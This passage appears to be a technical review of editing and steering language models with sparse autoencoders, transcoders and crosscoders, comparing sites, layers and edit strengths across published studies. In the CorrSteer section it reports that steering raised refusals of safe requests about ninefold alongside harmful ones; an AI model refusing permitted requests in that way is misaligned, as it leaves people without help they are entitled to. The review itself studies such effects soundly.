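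Attention dictionaries may also separate a word's meanings better. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". They checked whether the word's most active latent differed between the two sentences. When the meanings differed, the most active latent in GPT-2 Small differed more often in attention dictionaries than in residual or MLP dictionaries.

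This is useful evidence about what a dictionary contains, but Minegishi and colleagues did not edit anything at the three sites. A dictionary whose strongest latent changed with every sentence would also get a perfect score on this measure, so interpreting the result also requires knowing how often its strongest latent stays the same when the meaning does.

### What the output projection does to an edit

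Attention SAEs usually take as input the concatenated outputs of the heads, before the output projection W_O maps them into the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues chose this point because each part of a decoder direction then corresponds to one head. They estimate a head's share of a latent as the norm of its part divided by the sum of all the parts' norms. If two heads' parts have norms of 0.96 and 0.28 and the other parts are zero, the two heads' shares are about 77% and 23%.

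When a sparse autoencoder is trained on an attention block's activations just before the output projection W_O, each latent i has a decoder vector d_i in that space. In GPT-2, changing the latent by δ adds δW_O d_i to the residual stream. The direction of W_O d_i is fixed, but its length depends on how W_O scales d_i, so equal changes to two latents can add vectors of very different lengths.

With Gemma Scope's attention SAEs, an edit also passes through a normalisation step after W_O. This step divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then rescales each coordinate by a learned constant. If we ignore the constants and the projected output is (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54 and the block writes (0.85, 1.13). An edit that adds (3, 0) before normalisation changes the vector to (6, 4) and raises the root mean square to 5.10, so the block writes (1.18, 0.78).

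The edit changed only the first coordinate, but after normalisation the second fell by about a third. Both normalised vectors have length 1.41, and so would the result of any larger edit. Clamping an attention latent to higher values can turn the block's contribution towards a direction, but it cannot make the contribution grow without limit. Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries are applied after normalisation, so clamping their latents has no such limit. Setting an attention latent and an MLP latent to ten times their maximum can therefore produce very different amounts of change.

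*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept the same arrangement for the Gemma 3 models, so the problem remains. Laptev and colleagues trained their own attention dictionaries because of this problem. In Gemma 2 2B, the joined head outputs have 2,048 dimensions and the residual stream has 2,304, so one cannot directly compute the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other.

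### Editing all three sites together

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at all three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) in every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their attention SAEs read the activations after the output projection. They treated each latent and each error term as a node in a graph and looked for the nodes that matter to a particular behaviour.

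To find them, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a measure m of the output, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and estimate how m would change if a node took its value from the other prompt. The simplest estimate is

Δm ≈ g · (a_other − a_original),

where a is the node's value and g is the gradient of m with respect to it. For better accuracy, Marks and colleagues use gradients from several points between the two values. They call the result an indirect effect because it measures how the change of prompt affects the output through that node. In the terms used earlier, it estimates the total effect of an edit.

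They also estimate how nodes affect one another. For residual latents at two consecutive layers, they calculate the earlier latent's influence on the later one and subtract the part that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between. The remainder is carried along the residual stream. This separates the carried 4 from the newly written 2 in the example above, using gradients instead of cosines.

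For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the graph showed that some latents from the word embeddings and MLP outputs detected whether the subject was singular or plural. Other latents detected the boundaries of the inserted clause and helped move this information to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb. Across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Discarding the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, but discarding those at the block outputs did less harm. This agrees with the splicing results of Lieberum and colleagues.

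Marks and colleagues then used such a graph to repair a classifier. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They judged 55 of the graph's 67 latents irrelevant to profession and ablated those 55. On a balanced set, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the edited classifier raised its accuracy on profession to 93.1%.

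The repair shows that editing across sites can work, but not which site contributed most. Pythia also runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, which is unusual. An attention edit therefore doesn't reach the same layer's MLP, so adding a vector to either block's output has exactly the same effect as adding it to the residual stream after the layer.

Editing several sites in one layer also risks removing the same contribution twice. Suppose the MLP latent has a value of 2 and the residual latent has a value of 6. Ablating the MLP latent leaves 4 in the stream. If the residual SAE encodes the stream after that edit, the second ablation subtracts the remaining 4. If the second ablation uses the value saved from an unedited run, it subtracts 6 and leaves −2.

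### Steering through attention queries

One can also intervene before an attention block writes anything. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position so far. The comparisons give weights w_j that sum to 1, and the head outputs Σ w_j v_j, a weighted average of the value vectors v_j from those positions. Editing a query changes only the weights, so the head can draw on different words in the text, but its output is still a weighted average of the same value vectors.

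In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) train an SAE on the queries of each head at a middle layer. They average the codes of examples with a desired property. To steer, they then move the current code in small steps towards that average and away from the averages for other properties. This changes many latents at once and adapts the edit to the input.

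One comparison used the same strength setting for query and residual edits at layer 17. The residual edit changed later activations by ten to a hundred times as much, relative to the activations' length. But the strength setting is a step size, and equal steps in two different spaces need not produce equally large edits. Comparing task success with the change in next-token probabilities is more informative. As the strength increased, query steering reached similar task success to residual steering while changing those probabilities less.

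Results on a navigation task were more mixed. The models had to write a path through a grid, and in one version the path had to touch as few walls as possible:

| Model | Success, residual vector | Success, query SAE | Invalid paths, residual vector | Invalid paths, query SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.2% | 15.2% | 39.6% | 20.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 8.7% | 10.4% | 38.9% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 9.6% | 39.6% | 43.0% |

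The query method succeeded more often than the residual baseline in all three models, but produced more invalid paths in two of them. The comparison changes the method as well as the site, because the baseline adds a fixed vector while the query edit adapts to the input. The SAE seems to have contributed little to success, since optimising the queries directly without one gave success rates of 14.8%, 9.4% and 9.3%.

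Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also compare sites using fixed vectors and no SAEs, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the site. They scored answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. Query vectors scored higher than residual vectors in both models, 0.708 against 0.691 in Qwen and 0.787 against 0.757 in Llama. Query vectors also distorted next-token probabilities less in Qwen, with an average divergence of 0.031 against 0.107, but more in Llama, with 0.082 against 0.064. Queries may be a good place to steer, but these results do not show that steering there always causes less disruption.

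### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

An MLP-output SAE encodes the block's output, while a transcoder encodes the block's input and predicts its output, so the transcoder's latents approximate the block's computation. Ablating a transcoder latent removes one part of what the block would write but, as with an MLP-output SAE, leaves what earlier layers wrote in the residual stream.

McDougall and colleagues released transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some include a skip connection, a linear map from input to output, which can still write a concept's direction after the concept's latent is ablated. For example, if the latent writes 1.5 units of a direction and the skip connection writes 0.5, ablating the latent leaves the 0.5, along with whatever earlier layers wrote in that direction.

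Researchers can use a transcoder alongside the original MLP and keep the error term, or replace the MLP completely. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced one MLP with a transcoder trained to respond well to steering. During training, the researchers added an adjustable vector to 256 chosen latents, rewarded the desired behaviour and penalised changes in the model's responses to harmful requests. They also trained the unsteered replacement to match the original model. They then discarded the vector and fitted ordinary steering methods to the replacement's latents.

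Their target was corrigibility, a preference for answers that accept correction or modification. The table shows results for a vector trained only on that target, with no objective for protecting safety. Each cell gives the average probability of the corrigible answer, followed by the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, on safety datasets not used in training:

| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, steered |
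|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1%, 11.4% | 79.7%, 42.5% | 78.5%, 10.9% | 79.6%, 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7%, 17.2% | 74.1%, 20.4% | 79.3%, 16.3% | 84.7%, 15.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2%, 10.9% | 82.0%, 35.0% | 78.2%, 11.1% | 84.1%, 12.9% |

The reduction in harmful answers is large in the Gemma models, but the replacement had shifted towards corrigible answers before steering. In Gemma 3 4B, steering added only 1.1 percentage points to the replacement's score, compared with 2.6 to the original's. Part of the apparent effect of steering therefore came from training the replacement.

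Yu and colleagues matched the nominal length of the steering vectors after decoding, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on raw latent values. In the Gemma replacements, however, they set a latent to zero whenever steering made it negative, so the actual edit could differ from the nominal one.

The results are also weak evidence for choosing the MLP over the residual stream. The baseline adds its vector to the layer's output, and adding the same vector to the MLP output would have had the same effect, so the methods differ in the transcoder and its training. Without an ordinary transcoder for comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from sparse latents and how much from training the model to stay safe when steered.

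### Comparing sites at equal strength

Very few studies compare sites at matched edit strength. Laptev and colleagues removed each predecessor's value, whatever its size. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas matched step size, and Yu and colleagues matched vector lengths at effectively one site. None compared residual and block-output SAE latents in the same layer using vectors of equal length.

A simple test would compare edits of the same size. If the residual latent is at 6 and the MLP latent at 2, a researcher can clamp the residual latent to 4 in one run and ablate the MLP latent in another. Each edit subtracts a vector of length 2 if both decoder directions have length 1. If the directions are also identical, the two edits must give identical results, and any difference between fully ablating the residual latent and fully ablating the MLP latent comes from the amount removed, which is 6 for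 the first and 2 for the second.

Laptev and colleagues found a layer-7 pair whose directions have a cosine of 0.82. For such a pair, an MLP edit of length 2 removes 1.64 units along the residual latent's direction and makes a change of length 1.14 at right angles to it. Since the residual edit has the same length, a different effect on the output would reflect the different dictionaries. For attention latents, the researcher should measure the change after the projection and any normalisation, where it enters the residual stream.

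## The case for editing several layers at once

An edit at one layer changes what the stream contains at that point, but later layers may write more of the same concept. In the earlier example, blocks at layers 4, 9 and 12 add 1, 2 and 1 units of a direction, and layer 20 adds another 3. If the final layers are to receive none of it, a single edit has to be either too large or too late:

| Edit | Units after layer 12 | Units after layer 20 |
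|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| Subtract 7 at layer 12 | −3 | 0 |
| Subtract 7 at layer 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Subtract 4 at layer 12 and 3 at layer 20 | 0 | 0 |

After the early edit, the next layers receive −3 units of the concept, an amount that ordinary text may never produce. The late edit subtracts the right amount, but only after those layers have used the concept. With two smaller edits, those layers receive zero units throughout.

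Laptev and colleagues give much the same reason for editing many layers. Removing a concept with one edit may require a change large enough to alter the overall distribution of activations, which several small changes may avoid. They also suggest that removing a concept early lets later layers restore general information about language that the edit damaged, a form of self-repair that would help the editor.

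The example assumes that layer 20 writes 3 units regardless of its input. If it writes them only because the concept is already in the stream, ablating the latent at layer 12 removes all 7 units, and the second edit is unnecessary. If layer 20 instead compensates for the ablation by writing 5 units, the second edit has to subtract 5. The right size for the second edit therefore depends on how the model responds to the first.

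### How repeated edits add up

Suppose that four layers each have a latent with the same decoder direction, and that the stream contains none of that direction to begin with. The table shows how much of it the stream contains after each edit:

| Edit at each layer | After the first | After the second | After the third | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5, and the stream carries all of it | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
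| Add 5, and 80% survives to the next edit | 5 | 9 | 12.2 | 14.8 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 20% loss in the second row means that blocks between the edits write a little in the opposite direction. In general, if a share ρ survives each step, adding s at n layers leaves

s(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹) = s(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ).

With s = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the total approaches 25 as the number of layers grows. To finish with 5 units after four layers, a researcher would add about 1.7 at each layer, or 1.25 if the stream carries each addition forward in full (ρ = 1).

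Clamping avoids the build-up because it measures the latent before changing it. If 80% survives each step, the first clamp adds 5 and the other three add 1 each to replace what was lost. This works only if the SAE encodes the stream after the earlier edits. A clamp that uses values saved from an unedited run reads the latent as zero and adds 5 every time, just as addition does. Ablation with saved values has the same problem across layers as across the sites of one layer. In the example with layers 12 and 20, it subtracts 4 and then 7, which leaves the latent at −4.

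Clamping also works only if the later SAE detects what the earlier edit added. Researchers usually train the SAE for each layer separately, so two latents with similar descriptions may have different directions. If the second latent does not respond to the first one's direction, clamping it to 5 adds a full 5 units in a new direction. Four perpendicular vectors of length 5 add up to length 10, compared with 20 for four identical ones, so the edits build up more slowly, but clamping does not stop them from building up.

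### Suppressing and promoting a topic

Laptev and colleagues compared editing one layer with editing all layers up to it in Gemma 2 2B. To suppress the topic of scientific concepts, they started with ten residual latents at layers 3, 18 and 20 to 24 and used their matching method to find related latents in other layers. They multiplied each chosen latent's contribution by a factor r, where r = 0 ablates the latent and a negative r reverses its direction.

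The model continued the sentence "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" for up to 96 tokens. GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for how much it dealt with scientific concepts. With both ratings as fractions, the score was

(1 − topic) × coherence,

so an edit that removed physics by producing nonsense would score badly.

Editing all layers from 0 to ℓ gave better scores than editing layer ℓ alone. The latents found by matching also did better than the original ten over a range of strengths, so the choice of strength mattered less. Stronger single-layer edits did better than weaker ones and worked best at earlier layers. Weaker single-layer edits worked about equally well over a wider range of layers.

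Multi-layer edits had a clearer drawback when used to promote a topic. They usually strengthened the topic, but they could make the text less coherent. Laptev and colleagues tested this with four latents at layer 12, for anger, mental health, weddings and religion. They traced each latent through neighbouring layers and added the matching directions at every token of short continuations of "I think".

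This may be because the edits add up differently. Rescaling acts on whatever the stream contains, so if an early edit has already removed the topic, later latents are inactive and rescaling them does nothing. Added edits have no such limit and can keep accumulating. Laptev and colleagues tried to allow for this by reducing the strength with depth, in one version multiplying it by e^(−0.05ℓ) at layer ℓ. That decay is slow enough that, with one latent in every layer from 0 to 12, the strengths still add up to about 9.8 times the strength at layer 0.

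The suppression result fits the argument for several small edits but does not establish it. The multi-layer edit changed more latents and removed more from the stream in total, and Laptev and colleagues did not compare it with a single-layer edit of the same total size. They also tested suppression on only one topic and one prompt. In a smaller experiment on promoting the topic of research methods, the best result came from layer 5, although all their starting latents were at layer 12 or later. Some of the benefit of searching many layers may therefore come from finding a better place for one edit. (They did not tune the strengths in that experiment.)

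### One latent in total or one per layer

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) report exact figures for a similar comparison in *CorrSteer*. They recorded latent values while the model generated answers, and correlated each latent's value with whether the answer was correct or, for harmful requests, whether the model refused. One version of their method uses the single latent with the highest correlation in the whole model. Another uses the latent with the highest correlation in each layer except the first, which gives 25 latents in Gemma 2 2B. A third keeps only those of the 25 that improve the score on separate validation questions when used alone.

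The edit is addition. Each latent's coefficient is its average value on successful answers, and Cho and colleagues add that multiple of its decoder direction from the last token of the prompt onwards. The table gives average scores in percent, with the standard deviation over five random seeds, or three for GSM8K:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | One latent in total | One per layer | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
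| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 52.21 ± 0.04 | 52.99 ± 0.47 | 55.48 ± 0.59 | 54.70 ± 1.22 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests refused) | 46.61 ± 2.78 | 46.61 ± 0.76 | 73.75 ± 8.84 | 66.08 ± 20.20 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions about social groups) | 59.46 ± 0.21 | 62.39 ± 0.02 | 62.06 ± 0.84 | 66.00 ± 2.15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.44 ± 0.35 | 53.63 ± 0.72 | 40.34 ± 24.43 | 53.10 ± 0.74 |

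Editing one latent per layer did much better than editing a single latent on HarmBench and somewhat better on MMLU. On BBQ it did no better than a single latent, and the filtered set beat both with only 7 latents. On GSM8K it did far worse on average, but the standard deviation over three seeds was 24, which is consistent with two runs near the unsteered score and one that fell to about 12%. In that case, the multi-layer edit would be unreliable on this task rather than uniformly harmful.

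Cho and colleagues explain the GSM8K result by saying that a fixed edit cannot suit every step of a calculation. Answer length probably matters too. On MMLU the edit can affect only one generated token, while a GSM8K solution can run to 1,024 tokens and the model has to build on its own altered text. HarmBench answers can also be long, but a refusal may need only a suitable opening.

#### How hard each version pushes

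The version with one latent per layer also makes a much larger edit. In Cho and colleagues' list for HarmBench, the latent with the highest correlation is at layer 7 and has a coefficient of 5.0, while the coefficients of all 25 latents add up to about 495. The length of the combined vector also depends on the angles between the latents' directions. If the directions were all perpendicular and the layers passed each edit on unchanged, the length would be 131, still 26 times that of the single edit. For MMLU, the coefficient is 8.4 for the single latent, and the coefficients of all 25 add up to about 199.

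The single-latent result on HarmBench may therefore be a case of too small an edit. A direct test would raise that latent's coefficient until the text started to break down, or add one late latent at its own, much larger coefficient. (The one at layer 23 is 61.6.) Cho and colleagues report neither, but they do show how results change when they scale the coefficients on one seed:

| Scale | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU |
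|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Halving the strength removed about two-fifths of the gain on harmful requests, and doubling it made the model collapse. At the normal strength, refusals of safe requests rose ninefold, though Cho and colleagues describe them as staying low. So part of the HarmBench gain came from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

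On MMLU, a larger single-layer edit came close to the multi-layer one. Adding the SAE's decoder bias, a constant vector, along with the latent raised the score from 52.23% to 55.38%, compared with 56.32% for one latent per layer on the same seed. Adding the bias at many layers gave 54.38%, and the researchers attribute the drop to the constant building up from layer to layer. The larger single-layer edit also lowered the score on ambiguous BBQ questions to 54.00%.

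Much of the MMLU gain may also have come from correcting the format of the answers. Gemma 2 2B sometimes answered with something other than A, B, C or D. Restricting the unsteered model to those four letters raised its score to 55.39%, and the steered model scored less than one percentage point higher.

#### What the 25 latents have in common

The argument for editing many layers applies to a single concept that appears repeatedly in the stream. The 25 HarmBench latents represent different concepts, with automatic descriptions that include semicolons at layer 1, worship at layer 2, food at layer 22 and refusals at layer 25. Cho and colleagues therefore tested a combination of different directions that accompany success, and their result is little evidence of whether spreading one concept's edit over several layers is less disruptive than making it in one place.

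Small edits at many layers can also damage a model. When Cho and colleagues replaced the 25 MMLU latents with random ones, accuracy fell to 6.29%. Restricting the answers to the four letters raised it only to 28.66%, close to guessing, so the random edits had damaged more than the format of the answers.

Subtracting latents that were more active on wrong answers caused similar damage. On BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer, subtracting a single latent hardly changed accuracy (75.37%, compared with 75.42% unsteered), but subtracting one per layer reduced it to 12.15%. The amount subtracted was fixed whether or not the latent was active, so this was addition in the reverse direction, not ablation.

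The results on side effects support the same conclusion. Cho and colleagues measured the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. This share was higher with one latent per layer than with one latent in total on five of the eight benchmarks, and lower on the other three, including MMLU and HarmBench.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the multi-layer edit raised refusals on HarmBench from 0.71% to 17.86%, while the single-latent edit lowered them to 0.36%. The MMLU gain almost disappeared. The model scored 61.41% unsteered, 61.51% with one latent and 61.71% with one latent per layer. On a harder version of MMLU, editing only the 5 layers that passed the filter scored slightly higher than editing all 31, at 35.08% against 34.71%. A researcher who edits many layers should therefore check each one separately, because some may contribute nothing or do harm.

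### When the layers interact

Even well-chosen edits may not combine as their separate effects suggest. The residual stream carries most of its content from layer to layer, so SAEs trained separately on different layers learn much of the same information. Replacing the stream at an early layer also changes the input to every later SAE, possibly to something unlike its training data.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, try to reduce this overlap. They choose a few layers and fit an affine map that predicts the activation at each chosen layer from the one before. They then train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations at two consecutive chosen layers, its input is

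r = h₂ − (A h₁ + c),

apart from a rescaling. To reconstruct h₂, they pass the reconstruction of h₁ through the same map and add the SAE's reconstruction of r.

A one-dimensional example shows how this should help. Let A = 0.9 and c = 0, with h₁ = 10 and h₂ = 11. The map predicts 9 for h₂, so the second SAE receives the difference, 2. Suppose an earlier replacement lowers h₁ to 6 and the change passes through the model as the map predicts, so h₂ falls to 7.4. A plain SAE's input would fall from 11 to 7.4. The residualised SAE, or ReSAE, subtracts the new prediction of 5.4 and still receives 2. Its input stays the same only if the model responds to the edit as the map predicts.

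#### Replacing several layers

Poduval and colleagues measured the model's prediction loss after replacing activations at several layers with SAE reconstructions. In one test, each SAE received the activation from an unedited run. In the other, which they call sequential-online replacement, they made the replacements in order during a single run, so each SAE received an activation already changed by the earlier replacements.

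The clean-input test is a poor measure of how plain SAEs interact. Each replacement overwrites the whole residual stream, and the last one uses a clean input, so it erases the effects of the earlier replacements. The loss depends only on how well the last SAE reconstructs its layer. A ReSAE has an advantage in this test because its last reconstruction also uses the codes from earlier layers. The in-sequence test is closer to what happens when someone edits several layers in one run.

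To measure interaction, Poduval and colleagues define overinteraction as the rise in loss when they replace all the layers together, minus the sum of the rises when they replace each layer alone:

OI = Δ(all layers together) − Σ Δ(each layer alone)

If replacing two layers separately raises the loss by 0.3 and 0.4, and replacing both raises it by 0.5, the overinteraction is 0.5 − (0.3 + 0.4) = −0.2. The negative value means that the damage overlaps; it would be positive if the layers made each other's damage worse.

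In Pythia-1.4B, replacements at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 with plain SAEs together did much less damage than the single-layer results predicted, especially when the codes were very sparse. One likely reason is that once the first replacement has lost a piece of information, the later ones cannot lose it again. For ReSAEs that used at least 80 latents per token, the single-layer results predicted the combined effect much more closely.

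Predictable damage is not always smaller. In the same model, plain SAEs applied in sequence gave a lower loss than ReSAEs at 40 and 80 latents per token, but a higher loss at 160 and 320. A very sparse code may miss too much of the remainder, which no later step can recover.

The results were more consistent in Gemma 2 9B, where Poduval and colleagues chose layers spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart and used 160 latents per token. In-sequence replacement raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with plain SAEs. This is a large improvement, but even a rise of 0.74 cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token to less than half its former value.

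These figures come from replacing whole activations, which discards the error term at every chosen layer. If a researcher keeps the error terms, only the intended edits can interact, so the figures are a reason to avoid repeated splicing more than repeated edits.

#### Ablating latents at several layers

Poduval and colleagues also ablated latents linked to particular concepts. In one version, they ablated the n most relevant latents across all the chosen layers. In the other, they ablated the n most relevant in each layer. Two tests scored the result. The spurious-correlation test measures whether a classifier stops relying on a misleading attribute while keeping the useful information, and the targeted test measures whether ablation changes the intended concept's classifier more than others. Higher is better in both, and these are the results at 160 latents per token:

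| Test and model | Latents ablated | Plain SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation, Pythia-1.4B | n in total | 0.035 | −0.022 |
| Spurious correlation, Pythia-1.4B | n in each of 4 layers | −0.013 | −0.124 |
| Targeted change, Gemma 2 9B | n in total | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| Targeted change, Gemma 2 9B | n in each of 7 layers | 0.220 | 0.252 |

Plain SAEs scored higher on spurious correlations at all four sparsity levels and with both ways of choosing latents. Ablating latents in every layer gave a worse score than ablating only the most relevant ones, for both kinds of SAE and at every sparsity level. On the targeted test in Gemma, however, ablating latents in every layer gave a much better score.

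The comparison varies both the number of ablated latents and the number of layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spreading ablations across layers. Still, it suggests that ablating a concept wherever it appears can help when the aim is to change that concept as much as possible, but can do harm when the model must keep closely related information, because each further ablation may remove some of that too.

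### Crosscoders: one latent, several directions

Another way to deal with duplicated latents is to train one dictionary for several layers. A crosscoder encodes the activations from all of these layers into one code, and has a separate decoder for each layer. Each latent then has one value z and one direction per layer, d⁽¹⁾, d⁽²⁾ and so on.

This makes it unclear what it means to ablate the latent. Suppose that it accounts for 2, 5 and 6 units of the same direction after three consecutive layers. The stream accumulates, so the natural reading is that the first layer wrote 2 units, the second added 3 and the third added 1. If the blocks keep writing the same amounts, three possible edits give these results:

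| Edit | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Subtract the layer-1 term only | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Subtract the full term at each layer | 0 | −2 | −7 |
| Subtract only the new part at each layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extending an ordinary ablation by subtracting z d⁽ℓ⁾ at every layer repeatedly removes the part carried over from earlier layers. Dividing each subtraction by the number of layers reduces this overshoot but does not match what each layer wrote. Subtracting only the new part at each layer works in this example because the directions are the same and the blocks do not respond to the edits. In a real model, the blocks may change what they write after the first subtraction.

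The edit can also be defined as the smallest changes to the activations that make the latent's value zero when the crosscoder encodes them again. This avoids choosing a scale for each layer, but it requires an optimisation for every input, and the changes may zero the latent through a quirk of the encoder without removing the information that later layers use.

The value z depends on all the layers, including those after the first edit, so researchers have to run the whole model once to calculate z and again to apply the edit. The second run produces new activations, which may change z. Researchers who ablate a crosscoder latent therefore need to report which layers they edited, how much they subtracted at each, and whether they took z from the first run or the edited one.

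### Cross-layer transcoders: one read, several writes

Cross-layer transcoders remove part of this ambiguity because each latent reads from only one layer. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained at Anthropic, a latent reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

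ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over the layers k up to ℓ,

where a_k is the code at layer k. Each decoder predicts what an MLP adds and not the full stream, so a complete ablation can subtract the latent's contribution from each MLP output without counting the carried part twice.

A cross-layer transcoder can also replace a chain of similar latents with one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to latents at layer 1. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. With fewer duplicates, a researcher is less likely to ablate one Copenhagen latent and leave six others active.

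However, the shorter path may hide how the model reaches its answer. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two groups then strengthening each other. The cross-layer version does not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this exchange really happens in the model, the simpler explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

Editing several layers at once also risks counting the same effect twice. Suppose a latent writes 2 units at layer 5 and 1 unit at layer 6, and the second write represents the layer-6 MLP's normal response to the first. If a researcher adds 2 units at layer 5, the real MLP at layer 6 may add its 1 unit anyway. Adding the latent's layer-6 write as well would then give a total of 4 units, although the dictionary describes only 3.

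One remedy is to fix the MLP outputs across a range of layers, setting each to its value from an unedited run plus the latent's planned contribution. In the example, the layer-6 MLP can no longer respond, so the total is 3. Blocks after the range run normally and can respond to the whole edit. However, this method removes any real response inside the range that the dictionary doesn't include. The researcher must also choose where the range ends, since a short range leaves out some of the latent's later writes and a long one leaves few blocks free to respond.

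Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their simplified model predicts the effects of an edit. For each prompt, this model keeps attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and adds correction terms so that its unedited activations match the real ones. One layer after a change, its activations moved in roughly the same direction as the real model's (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers. Researchers can therefore use a dictionary that spans many layers to find a candidate for a coordinated edit, but they still need to run the real model to see the edit's effects.

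Cross-layer dictionaries may also help narrow down which layers are worth editing. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) used them to score how much each layer of an image model contributed to the final representation. Keeping only the contributions of the four highest-scoring layers out of twelve recovered the original classification accuracy.

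### A test on rhyming poems

Cross-layer edits became well known through an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that the model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Latents for possible rhyme words were active at the newline before the second line of a couplet. Suppressing them and adding a latent for another word changed the ending only when the edit was at that newline. In a test on 25 poems, adding a latent for a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

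Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar edit in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public cross-layer transcoders. Each edit changed one token position, at the latent's own layer and every later layer. It set latents for the natural rhyme to −s and added s times a latent for a different rhyme, with s between 0.5 and 100.

When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, the edit worked only at or next to the last token. There it raised the new word's probability from almost zero to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In the five Qwen3 combinations of model and transcoder, that probability never exceeded 0.009. Edits at the newline had no effect on the rhyme in any of the seven combinations.

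The latents the edit was meant to suppress were already inactive at the position where it worked, so setting them to −s only added their directions in reverse. The successful edits therefore combined two additions, as in Cho and colleagues' subtraction experiment, and did not test whether the model needed an active latent for the original rhyme.

Jacopin then edited the models at the newline and let them write the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme, about six words later, did not change in the intended way in any of the four combinations tested. The edit was strong enough to determine the next token, so a weak edit does not explain why the rhyme failed to change as intended.

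The last test used no latents. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the entire residual stream at the newline from one to the other. Copying it at every layer produced the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying, a difference that is not statistically significant. Copying it at one layer at a time produced 10. The newline has little influence on the rhyme in this model, and editing every layer there did not make up for that.

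These results do not contradict the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is probably far larger. The search methods also differed. Jacopin looked for latents whose decoder directions favour rhyme words, whereas the Anthropic researchers traced latents back from completed poems. The copying test avoids this difference in method, but it covered only Gemma 2 2B.

The edits that worked did not require writing to several layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, transcoders trained separately for each layer raised the chosen word's probability by 0.986 at the last token, while cross-layer transcoders raised it by 0.87 to 0.92.

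## Whether later layers make up for a removed latent

If ablating a latent barely changes the model's answer, the latent may have mattered little, or self-repair may have hidden its effect. The same activation may also contain the same information elsewhere. Only self-repair gives a researcher a reason to edit again further on. (Later layers can also ignore a push that is too small, which is a separate question.)

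Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed component's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Most of the research on self-repair removed attention heads or whole layers, not latents, and it found several mechanisms.

### Backup heads and weaker erasure

The first known case came from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the margin between the right name and the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

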